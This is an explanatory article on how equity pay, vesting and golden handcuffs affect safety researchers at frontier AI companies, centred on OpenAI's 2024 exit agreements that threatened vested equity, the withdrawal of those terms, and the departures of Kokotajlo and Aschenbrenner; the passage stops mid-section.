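# Equity pay, vesting and golden handcuffs for safety staff at frontier AI companies

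## How equity pay and vesting work at AI companies

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning ownership in the company or a right to a share of its value. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted the practice from Silicon Valley start-ups, which had little cash and offered stock to people willing to take the risk. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, also adds equity to its salaries. Employees earn this equity over several years and normally lose any unearned portion if they leave early. Pay that makes leaving costly is usually called "golden handcuffs".

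Safety staff receive equity on much the same terms as their colleagues. They test AI models for dangerous behaviour and develop ways of keeping them under human control, so they are often among the first to learn that something is wrong, and outsiders depend on their willingness to report it. An employee with several million dollars in company stock has a financial reason to stay and keep quiet. The strength of that incentive depends a good deal on how the stock works. In 2024, the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements made the issue a public controversy.

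### From grant to share

Equity pay starts with a grant. The company offers a new employee a dollar amount of stock and converts it into a fixed number of shares at that day's price. If the share price later doubles, the grant is worth twice as much, and the employee only has to stay to benefit.

A vesting schedule sets when granted stock becomes the employee's own. American technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, in monthly or quarterly steps. Many schedules begin with a cliff, an initial period when nothing vests. When the cliff ends, all the stock for that period vests at once. Cliffs had long lasted a year, but AI companies competing for staff have moved away from that, and OpenAI was removing its cliffs by the end of 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI employee stock pay hits record $1.5 million average* (2025). Employees who resign or are dismissed normally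 keep their vested equity and lose the rest.

Under these rules alone, an employee's unvested stock would shrink each month and run out after four years. Refresh grants prevent this by adding more stock, often yearly, with a separate vesting schedule for each grant. If an employee receives the same amount of stock every year and each grant vests evenly over four years, then from the fourth grant onward the unvested balance is two and a half times the yearly grant just after a new grant arrives and falls to one and a half times just before the next. As long as the grants continue, there is no natural date on which the employee can leave without forfeiting stock.

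Stock comes in several forms. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver a share once the holder has met set conditions. At a listed company, the condition is normally that the employee works there for a required number of months. US tax law treats the share as wages, at its market value on the day it is delivered, and the employee can sell some of the stock to pay the tax.

A private company's shares have no open market, so if its RSUs vested on service alone, an employee could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars in tax on stock they couldn't sell. Private companies therefore often use double-trigger vesting, which delivers shares only once the employee has met the service condition and the company has been sold or listed on a stock market. This postpones the tax, but employees sometimes wait years for shares they have already worked for. People who leave in the meantime usually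 keep the units whose service condition they met, but many plans set an expiry date, and the units lapse if the company hasn't been sold or listed by then.

An option instead gives the employee the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, normally the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. It pays off only if the share rises above that price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.91. The company listed at $83 a share. At those prices, someone with 100,000 options would pay $291,000 for stock worth $8.3 million.

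Exercising options can also bring a large tax bill on the gain, depending on the type of option. Many employers give departing employees only about ninety days to exercise vested options before they lapse, although some allow years. An employee who leaves a private company can therefore lose vested options because they cannot raise the money to buy the shares in time.

For years, OpenAI used its own form of equity pay, the profit participation unit (PPU). It was part of the company's earlier capped-profit structure, which limited what investors could earn. A PPU gave its holder a claim on future profits instead of an ordinary share, so its value depended even more than usual on terms the company had written.

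### What safety staff earn

California and several other states require employers to publish salary ranges, so the cash part of safety pay is fairly easy to see. OpenAI has advertised two safety jobs, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, for work on AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), where "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* are for similar work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Google DeepMind has also advertised a senior post on the safety training of its Gemini models.

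| Company and role | Posted salary | In addition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | equity |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight researcher | $250,000–$445,000 | equity, possible bonus |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | equity, optional matching of equity donations |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety research engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% bonus target, equity |
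| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist, Gemini safety | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% bonus target, equity |

Google DeepMind's salaries are lower, though its bonuses narrow the gap. A senior scientist at the top of the salary range who meets the bonus target earns about $456,000 in cash. None of the five listings gives a value for the equity, which makes up most of the pay at OpenAI and Anthropic.

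OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, called it the highest figure for any technology start-up in history. The Wall Street Journal reported the number from financial data that OpenAI had shown investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The article also reports that the average was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. Stock pay was 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 14.6% at Alphabet and around 6% across 18 technology companies.

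That average covers about 4,000 people, from recruiters to star scientists, so it is only a rough guide to what a safety researcher receives. If an agent safety researcher earned a salary of $440,000, the middle of the posted range, and received the average stock award, stock would make up more than three-quarters of their pay for the year. Some colleagues earn far more. According to Calcalist, one-time bonuses in 2025 reached several million dollars for some members of OpenAI's research and engineering teams.

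Anthropic's figures are even larger, but they can't be compared with OpenAI's yearly figure because they count all the stock that staff hold in options and RSUs, built up over several years and valued at the listing price. EconoTimes multiplied the shares under options and RSUs by $83 to get $232.5 billion, then divided by about 5,300 employees to get $43.9 million each.

That figure is a poor guide to a typical holding. It ignores tax and about $5.2 billion in exercise costs, and early employees hold far more than recent ones. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cited an estimate that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited a model in which 600 people reach that level and up to 2,800 have more than $10 million. If the model is roughly right,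 the median employee has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. For most people, that is still enough to affect a decision about leaving.

### Four ways equity can bind

"Golden handcuffs" suggests a single restraint. In fact equity can hold an employee back in four ways, and they discourage different acts.

Unvested stock discourages employees from leaving. EconoTimes found that the roughly 1.03 billion Anthropic RSUs in its calculation had not yet met their service condition on the day the shares began trading, so employees had to keep working to receive them. At $83 each, these units come to about $85 billion, or some $16 million per employee on average. Some of the options are probably unvested too. Employees who are fired lose the same stock as those who resign, so unvested stock also discourages internal dissent and public criticism when employees think either might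 get them fired. This restraint ends when they leave, because they have no unvested stock left to lose.

Unlike unvested stock, vested stock gives employees no reason to stay, because they keep it after leaving. It does discourage them from acts that could lower the company's value, especially public criticism, but also reporting to a regulator or campaigning internally to delay a profitable product. Employees usually risk losing less than the size of their holding suggests. If an employee with $10 million in stock speaks out and the price drops by 1%, the employee loses $100,000, and most criticism probably moves the price by much less than 1%.

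Equity may also bias employees' judgement of their company. Aspiriant's *Planning for What’s Next at Anthropic*, a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, warns of "concentration risk" when a person's salary, future equity and investments all depend on one company. The adviser means financial risk, but someone in that position also has a lasting motive to believe that the company is doing well and behaving well. Employees who plan to give their stock to charity still have this motive, because they want the gift to be large. Anthropic offers to match some donations of equity, which may strengthen the motive.

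Equity can also give employees a financial motive to dissent internally. A serious accident would damage the company that caused it, so an employee with a large holding gains if managers listen to a warning in time. But this motive covers only harm that would lower the share price, and much of the harm that worries safety researchers would fall on people outside the company. It also gives employees more reason to warn managers privately than to speak publicly.

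Under some contract terms, employees can lose even vested stock. A company may reserve a right of clawback, which lets it take back or cancel equity an employee has already earned, and may use that right to enforce other promises. These are usually a non-disparagement clause, in which the employee promises not to criticise the company, and a release of claims, in which a departing employee agrees not to sue it. OpenAI's exit agreements combined such terms until 2024. These terms most strongly deter public criticism after a person has left, when they no longer have unvested stock to lose. The threatened loss does not depend on how much harm the criticism does, so a former employee could lose all their vested equity over a mild remark that does not affect the share price.

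A private company can control who sells its shares, because they do not trade on an exchange and its rules often require its consent to a private sale. Staff therefore rely on tender offers, organised sales in which they may sell some shares to chosen buyers or back to the company. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes these sales as the main way for staff to cash out before a listing. In its latest, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion in shares from current and former employees. The report adds that the longer a company stays private, the more its employees' stock becomes a tax and cash-flow problem for them. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14 billion, under a line describing tender offers as "just a release valve".

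Whoever runs the sale decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. A critic whom the company excludes still owns the shares but cannot turn them into cash. The risk of exclusion discourages public criticism, especially by former employees waiting for the next sale, and it can make current employees careful about dissent if they suspect that managers keep a list of critics. If a company offers better terms to current staff than to former staff, it also discourages leaving. The company has less control once its shares trade publicly, although a lock-up can delay insiders' sales for some months. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, the day after the company announced their price (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's staff are better placed from the start because Alphabet's shares already trade on an exchange. Alphabet is also so much larger than its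 AI laboratory that criticism of the laboratory's safety work is less likely to move the share price.

### What leaving costs

Suppose a safety researcher joins an AI company with a $4 million stock grant that vests monthly over 48 months, with a six-month cliff. Soon after the grant, the share price triples and then stays level. The grant is now worth $12 million, and the researcher earns $250,000 of it for each month of work.

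If the researcher leaves at month 4, before the cliff ends, they forfeit all $12 million. At month 6, the first $1.5 million vests at once. By month 12, the researcher owns $3 million and would forfeit $9 million by leaving. By month 36, they own $9 million and would forfeit $3 million. If the share price had not risen, the researcher would have forfeited $4 million by leaving at month 4, $3 million at month 12 and $1 million at month 36.

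The $9 million in stock forfeited by resigning at month 12 is pay for the next 36 months of work. A researcher who resigns does not do that work and can earn money elsewhere during those months. The cost of leaving is therefore the salary and stock the old job would have paid over that period, minus what the next job would pay. News reports tend to overstate this cost by presenting the full value of the forfeited stock as what the person "gave up".

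Suppose another employer then offers the same salary and $1 million a year in stock, the same rate as in the researcher's original offer. The last column below subtracts the value of that stock over the months that remained on the old schedule.

| Month of leaving | Stock kept | Stock forfeited | True cost with the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | $12 million | $8.3 million |
| 6 | $1.5 million | $10.5 million | $7 million |
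| 12 | $3 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| 36 | $9 million | $3 million | $2 million |

From the cliff onwards, the true cost of leaving equals the growth in the value of the unvested stock. The new employer replaces what the researcher's work was worth at hiring, but has no reason to match the gain from having joined before the share price tripled. If the price had stayed flat, leaving after the cliff would have cost nothing, and if it had halved, the researcher would have gained by leaving. The rise in the share price since the grant is therefore a better measure of how strongly the grant discourages leaving than its size is, and at OpenAI and Anthropic that rise has been steep. Month 4 is a special case because $1 million of the loss is stock for work the researcher had already done, which is why the loss from leaving before a cliff is out of proportion to the cliff's length.

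Face value also overstates the loss because unvested stock in a single company is risky and its owner cannot sell it. A cautious person would accept a smaller sum in cash instead.

The cost of leaving depends on what the next job pays. For a researcher whom rival companies want, it may pay at least as much as the old one. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes leading researchers moving repeatedly between AI companies, some because they wanted equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before a listing. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. If a rival matches the $3 million a year that the old stock had come to pay, leaving at month 12 costs the researcher nothing.

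Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues optimistically that skilled researchers have real power over how their companies behave because they are so hard to replace, with the best receiving packages of $5 million or more a year. It cites employees who opposed military contracts, asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own company and wrote open letters calling for whistleblower protection. These employees in all likelihood held stock, so their dissent counts against any claim that owning equity reliably silences staff.

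But the power depends on a believable threat to leave, and for safety staff that threat is weaker than it looks. A researcher who objects to one company's conduct can take a rival's offer, but one who thinks the whole race to build more capable AI is dangerous would be joining another competitor in it by doing so. The alternatives are mostly universities, non-profit groups and government, which pay no stock. If the researcher in our example left at month 12 for a non-profit salary of $200,000, down from $440,000, they would give up the full $9 million in stock and another $720,000 in salary over the remaining three years.

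Expectations about AI may make staff even more reluctant to leave. Some researchers in the Axios account worry that they could lose bargaining power as AI eventually automates more of model development. The sooner someone expects this, the less they will count on future job offers and the more they will value stock that vests in the next few years.

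## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in mid-May 2024. They led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a friendly message. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then explained a few days later that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture of safety. Several other safety researchers had left in the months before and said little or nothing about why.

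*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published in the news site Vox on 17 May, suggested a reason for the silence. It described an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. On 22 May Piper published a second Vox report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that explained how the threat worked and which executives had signed the papers behind it.

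### How the documents worked together

Staff held units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, LLC, rather than owning OpenAI stock directly, according to a resignation letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to a departing employee. Under that letter, the units stopped vesting on the employee's last day, which is normal, but OpenAI had unusual terms for units that had already vested.

OpenAI's power over vested units came from the holding company's incorporation papers, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed on 10 April 2023. Vox found that all three signatures on the page were his. Under the papers, former employees who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost their vested units. OpenAI could also reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and could decide at its absolute discretion who could sell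 units in a tender offer.

The dismissal power affected people who still worked at OpenAI. An employee with $4 million in vested stock and $2 million in unvested stock would normally risk only the unvested $2 million by provoking a dismissal, but under these terms risked all $6 million. Staff tended to assume that their vested equity was safe, so the clause became a much stronger reason for caution once the press had published it.

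The 60-day condition also appeared in the grant papers that employees signed when they joined, but few gave it much thought. Departing employees routinely sign a release of claims, so someone who read the papers closely would have expected to sign an ordinary release and keep their units.

Departing employees received a termination letter saying that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the letter.

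Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release, which went far beyond a waiver of claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces its main clauses. The departing employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Unlike a defamatory statement, a disparaging one can be true, so the clause covered accurate criticism, and it had no end date. The employee also agreed to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever".

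An employee who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit. A former employee who had sold every unit, and so had no equity left for OpenAI to cancel, could still, in principle, face a claim for more than they owned.

Besides banning disparagement, the agreement included a promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. Readers disagreed about how broad this promise was. The LessWrong post took it as a ban on doing anything that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing those business relationships, and the post's writers conceded that he might be right.

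When employees joined OpenAI, they agreed that they would sign a "release". The arrangement depended on that word, because OpenAI decided what the release contained only when they left.

### Seven days to sign

The holding company papers allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to go through them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity", added that this was true for everyone, and wrote that the company was "just doing things by the book".

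A week is a short time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a long agreement with millions of dollars at stake. For comparison, US federal law gives workers aged 40 and over at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age discrimination claims.

Vox reported that most of the former employees gave in. After one declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his units and warned instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers. He called the company's methods a "legal retaliation toolbox".

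### Why this was not severance

Many companies offer departing employees severance in return for signing a release, and some also ask for a promise not to criticise the company. Someone who refuses does not get the severance but keeps everything they have already earned. OpenAI's exit agreement offered no new money. In return for signing, employees kept equity that had already vested.

Suppose an employee leaves with $2 million in vested equity. Under an ordinary severance offer, the company might pay them $100,000 to sign an exit agreement. The table compares that offer with OpenAI's terms, assuming OpenAI carries out its threat.

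| | Employee signs | Employee refuses | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary severance | $2.1 million | $2 million | $100,000 |
| OpenAI's exit terms | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

A company that pays for silence has some reason to ask for it only where it matters, but OpenAI's terms cost it nothing. This may help explain why it made them part of its standard exit papers. Employees also stood to lose more by refusing as their equity vested and OpenAI's value rose. The longest-serving employees therefore had the most to lose, and they often knew the most about the company.

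OpenAI asked departing employees to agree to non-disparagement before it had any equity to threaten. One person who worked there in 2017, when it was only a non-profit, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that their exit agreement included non-disparagement but no threat to equity, because they had none. Another former employee, who left before the vesting cliff and so had no vested equity, was never under a non-disparagement agreement. The threat to equity dates from 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

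The difference from severance also matters in law because a contract generally needs consideration, meaning each side gives something in exchange. Handing over something you already owe usually doesn't count. If the vested units already belonged to the employee, OpenAI gave nothing for the promise of silence, and a court might refuse to enforce it.

OpenAI's best answer would be that the grant papers had always required a release, so an employee who hadn't signed one had not yet met the conditions for keeping the units. This is a reasonable argument for a plain waiver of claims. It is much weaker for a lifelong ban on criticism, because nothing in the grant papers suggested that the release would include one.

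OpenAI could also have argued that its profit participation units were closer to a share in a partnership than to ordinary stock, so Silicon Valley's customs about vested stock did not apply. Altman gave up that argument when he wrote in his apology that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop".

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A former employee who signed the agreement and later worked with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. The threat could still work, because an employee who wanted to test it would have had to refuse to sign, put their units at risk and pay for a legal dispute with a company worth about $80 billion. They might have had only a week to decide.

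### The reversal of May 2024

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions in time for her first report. After the report appeared on Friday 17 May, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

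Altman responded on X the next day, repeating that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision allowing it to do so, said he was embarrassed by it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the company had already begun to correct its paperwork and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

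That offer was of limited use. Former employees who took it up were in effect telling the chief executive that they might want to criticise his company, which still decided whether they could sell their units.

Kwon also apologised in a message to staff that was leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019 and wrote that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that it having taken so long "is on me". At a company-wide meeting about the clause, Altman again said that he had not known of it, according to Futurism.

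The second Vox report, on 22 May, made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company papers, and Kwon had signed the termination letter. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, but Kwon said in a statement that OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused.

Altman approved the papers by signing them, but he may not have read them. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may have known nothing about the emails to departing staff. But a power to cancel vested equity is not a routine clause, and a lawyer would be unlikely to add it without asking anyone. It is harder to argue that Kwon was unaware of the threat, because the letter he signed stated it in a single plain sentence.

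OpenAI's claim that it was already fixing the problem is also open to doubt. If Kwon's team caught the provision about a month before his message, it knew by roughly the third week of April. Yet one of the published exit agreements, signed by Lightcap and dated 29 April, still contains the old terms. OpenAI may have been drafting new paperwork by then, but it was still using the old version.

### What the release memo promised

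In a message to former employees on 23 May, OpenAI said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company released former staff from their promises not to disparage it or recruit its employees, and said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that OpenAI also shared the memo with current staff and apologised for "only changing this language now".

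The release went much further than Altman's offer five days earlier, because past employees no longer had to ask. The one stated exception was anyone whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

A mutual non-disparagement clause is fairer than a one-sided one, and a former employee who negotiated one may want OpenAI to remain bound by it. But the people with enough bargaining power to get a mutual clause were probably senior, and Sutskever was reportedly among them. The exception for mutual clauses may therefore have left some of the best-informed former employees bound not to criticise OpenAI.

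The wording of the emails also varied. One person who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had received an email in which the company said it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another person's email released them only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses, which left in place the clause that kept the agreement secret.

A third former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released them from the agreement, but that would reveal its existence, which they had promised to keep secret. They wrote to human resources for permission and received it. Other former employees may have been less persistent or stayed quiet.

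Outsiders therefore had trouble finding out who was free to speak. The LessWrong post listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 of them might have signed exit agreements. At the start of June 2024, only five had publicly confirmed their release. The post invited anyone free of the terms to say so, which would make the others' silence more informative.

Neither 500 nor five is a good measure of how many people remained bound. The 500 came from an incomplete list of former employees, not from signed agreements, and several people on it soon replied that they had never signed. The five includes only public announcements, and the memo probably reached far more people.

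It was also unclear whether the memo was binding. The former employee at METR pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. Only OpenAI had approved the email. A company that says it does not "intend" to enforce a contract can also change its mind. Still, a court might well hold OpenAI to its word, especially if a former employee had relied on the memo before speaking out. Suing a former safety researcher after such a public apology would also have badly damaged OpenAI.

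### The powers that remained

In the memo, OpenAI promised not to use its power to cancel vested units, but the holding company documents at the time still contained the clauses that gave it that power. Former employees told Vox that this worried them. They thought the documents gave OpenAI so many ways to retaliate that its giving up any one of them was only partly reassuring.

They were most concerned about OpenAI's control of tender offers. The memo contained no commitment to let everyone sell, and a company can block a critic from selling and still truthfully say that it has never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change. That assurance covered people who joined a competitor, but not people who criticised the company.

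Confidentiality agreements also stayed in force. These are normal at technology companies, and a laboratory developing powerful AI has good reasons to protect its methods, but they cover much of the evidence that would support a safety complaint. After the memo, former employees could give their opinion of OpenAI and criticise what was already public, but most of what they had seen inside the company remained confidential.

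### A threat that OpenAI never carried out

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. No known case contradicts this, and it matters to the people who left, because they kept what they had earned. But it is weak evidence that the terms did no harm. If the threat of cancellation pressured nearly everyone into signing, the company would have had almost no units to cancel.

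Very few people refused the agreement, so the zero doesn't mean that everyone ignored an empty threat. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names several former employees who were never bound by the terms, in some cases because OpenAI may not have offered them the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, is the only one listed who clearly received the agreement and turned it down, and he believed at the time that he would lose his units by doing so.

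A simple calculation shows why so many signed. Let *E* be the value of an employee's vested units, *p* the probability, in the employee's view, that OpenAI will cancel them after a refusal, and *V* the amount the employee would pay to remain free to criticise. Leaving aside legal costs, the employee does better by signing if

*p* × *E* > *V*.

If *E* is $2 million and *p* is only 5%, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $100,000. Few people who had no plans to criticise OpenAI would pay that much for the right to do so. A cautious person would sign even if *p* were lower, since the units might be most of what they owned.

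The decision depends on the employee's own estimate of *p* at the time. OpenAI's representatives raised that estimate when they wrote that refusing could affect a person's equity and that this was "true for everyone". The secrecy clause made the estimate hard to correct, because departing employees could not ask those who had left earlier what had happened to them. An assurance in May 2024 that OpenAI would never cancel units came too late for people who had already signed, but those who left afterwards could refuse with much less fear of losing theirs.

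It is harder to say how much criticism the agreements prevented. The former employee at METR wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought that having signed probably had some effect, mainly because they wanted a reputation for keeping their promises. They named three stronger reasons researchers hold back: confidentiality agreements, the informal power of AI companies to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts.

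This testimony counts against the idea that equity explained all the silence. But the writer had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to them that the company could take it back or stop them from selling. People who still held millions of dollars in units and had received one of the warning emails were in a different position.

The secrecy clause also did harm because outsiders could easily take a former employee's silence to mean they had no serious criticism. Some former staff had taken senior roles in AI policy and safety testing, including at the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* questioned how people could evaluate a company fairly if they had a legal duty not to disparage it.

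One reply was that people in these roles avoid public attacks on companies anyway, and that several of the jobs require them to give up their equity. That probably removes much of the agreements' practical effect, but a government that hires an evaluator still needs to know about any duty not to criticize a company, and the evaluator had promised not to mention it.

### What has come out since

The question of what Altman knew came up again in April 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, claimed that the organisation had betrayed its non-profit mission. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy, had asked the court for permission to file a brief in the case.

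The researcher Todor Markov submitted a declaration about the exit agreements. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how involved he was. Markov concluded that Altman was probably misleading staff on other important matters too, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, its published principles on developing AI for everyone's benefit. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman.

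Markov worked for Anthropic by then, so he had a competitor's reasons to think badly of OpenAI. But speaking was against his financial interest. He told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration adds a former employee's sworn account to the evidence about Altman. The main documentary evidence is still Altman's April 2023 signature, which doesn't show whether he had read what he signed.

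The list of twelve also hints at what the agreements had suppressed. William Saunders, who resigned from the superalignment team in February 2024, had answered "no comment" when asked why. Fourteen months later he signed a public criticism of the company. The exit terms may have kept him quiet until OpenAI withdrew them, but OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company had also given former employees a new reason to speak.

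Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, explaining in her order that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues the court then had to decide. In refusing it, she did not decide whether Markov's account was true.

Musk's case ended in May 2026 with a jury verdict for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission and its turn to profit, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had known about the exit terms or whether they were lawful. In 2024, whistleblowers had separately complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from reporting to the government.

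No court seems to have ruled on whether OpenAI could have enforced its threat to vested equity. The company dropped the threat within a week of the first Vox report, before any former employee had to sue to keep their units.

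## Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the right to warn letter

Two researchers refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in the spring of 2024, while the company was still using the old terms. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned and expected to lose stock he had already earned. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner just before his first stock vested, then offered him equity if he signed. Both men later publicly explained their decisions.

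### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. His forecasts alarmed him. In a June 2024 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. He resigned in April 2024 and told his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

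Kokotajlo valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, while TIME put it at roughly $2 million. The equity had no open market, and he wrote at the time that he wasn't sure how to value it. He thought it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million and made up exactly 85%, the rest of the family's net worth was about $300,000.

In a public statement that June, Kokotajlo said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made it clear that he would lose the equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided his freedom to speak up later mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical, and the company accepted his decision.

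Kokotajlo had no particular criticism ready. Soon after leaving, he wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say, that media attention scared him a bit, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise the company later. In the previous section's calculation, his *p* was close to 1, so *V*, the value he put on that freedom, must have been more than about $1.7 million. That reading is less certain because he also objected to the contract on ethical grounds, and someone who thinks a contract is wrong may refuse it without planning to criticise anyone.

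Kokotajlo's refusal also helped outsiders learn about the terms. When he first mentioned the equity on an internet forum, some readers assumed he meant unvested stock, since companies don't normally take back vested stock. Former employees who had signed could not correct them without breaking their promise of secrecy, but Kokotajlo had made no such promise. Vox mentioned his decision in its reporting.

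Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. He resigned in April, so his 60 days would have run out on 31 May at the earliest, and before then, on 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented him without charge, later wrote that the company had restored the equity. Lessig also argued to Gazetteer SF in June 2024 that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer can't withhold to obtain a signature. If that reasoning extends to OpenAI's unusual units, the company never had a right to cancel them, though Kokotajlo could not count on that when he refused to sign.

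Kokotajlo was still under the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI. According to Gazetteer SF, he said on the podcast Hard Fork that this made it "tricky" to give details of what was going wrong at the company. When co-host Casey Newton told him his warnings weren't connecting with ordinary people, Kokotajlo replied that the dangers were evident from public information.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that Cullen O'Keefe, Gretchen Krueger and Evan Hubinger were also free of the non-disparagement terms. But it isn't clear that any of the three refused the terms, and only a refusal would show that someone was willing to risk their equity.

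### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023. In April 2024 the company fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder, which cited The Information.

Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 that called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". He said he sent the memo to a couple of board members after a major security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so.

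In spring 2024, a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI and whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI. The company then searched his files and found the alleged leak, a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that sharing such ideas was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed a sensitive detail first. When he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028.

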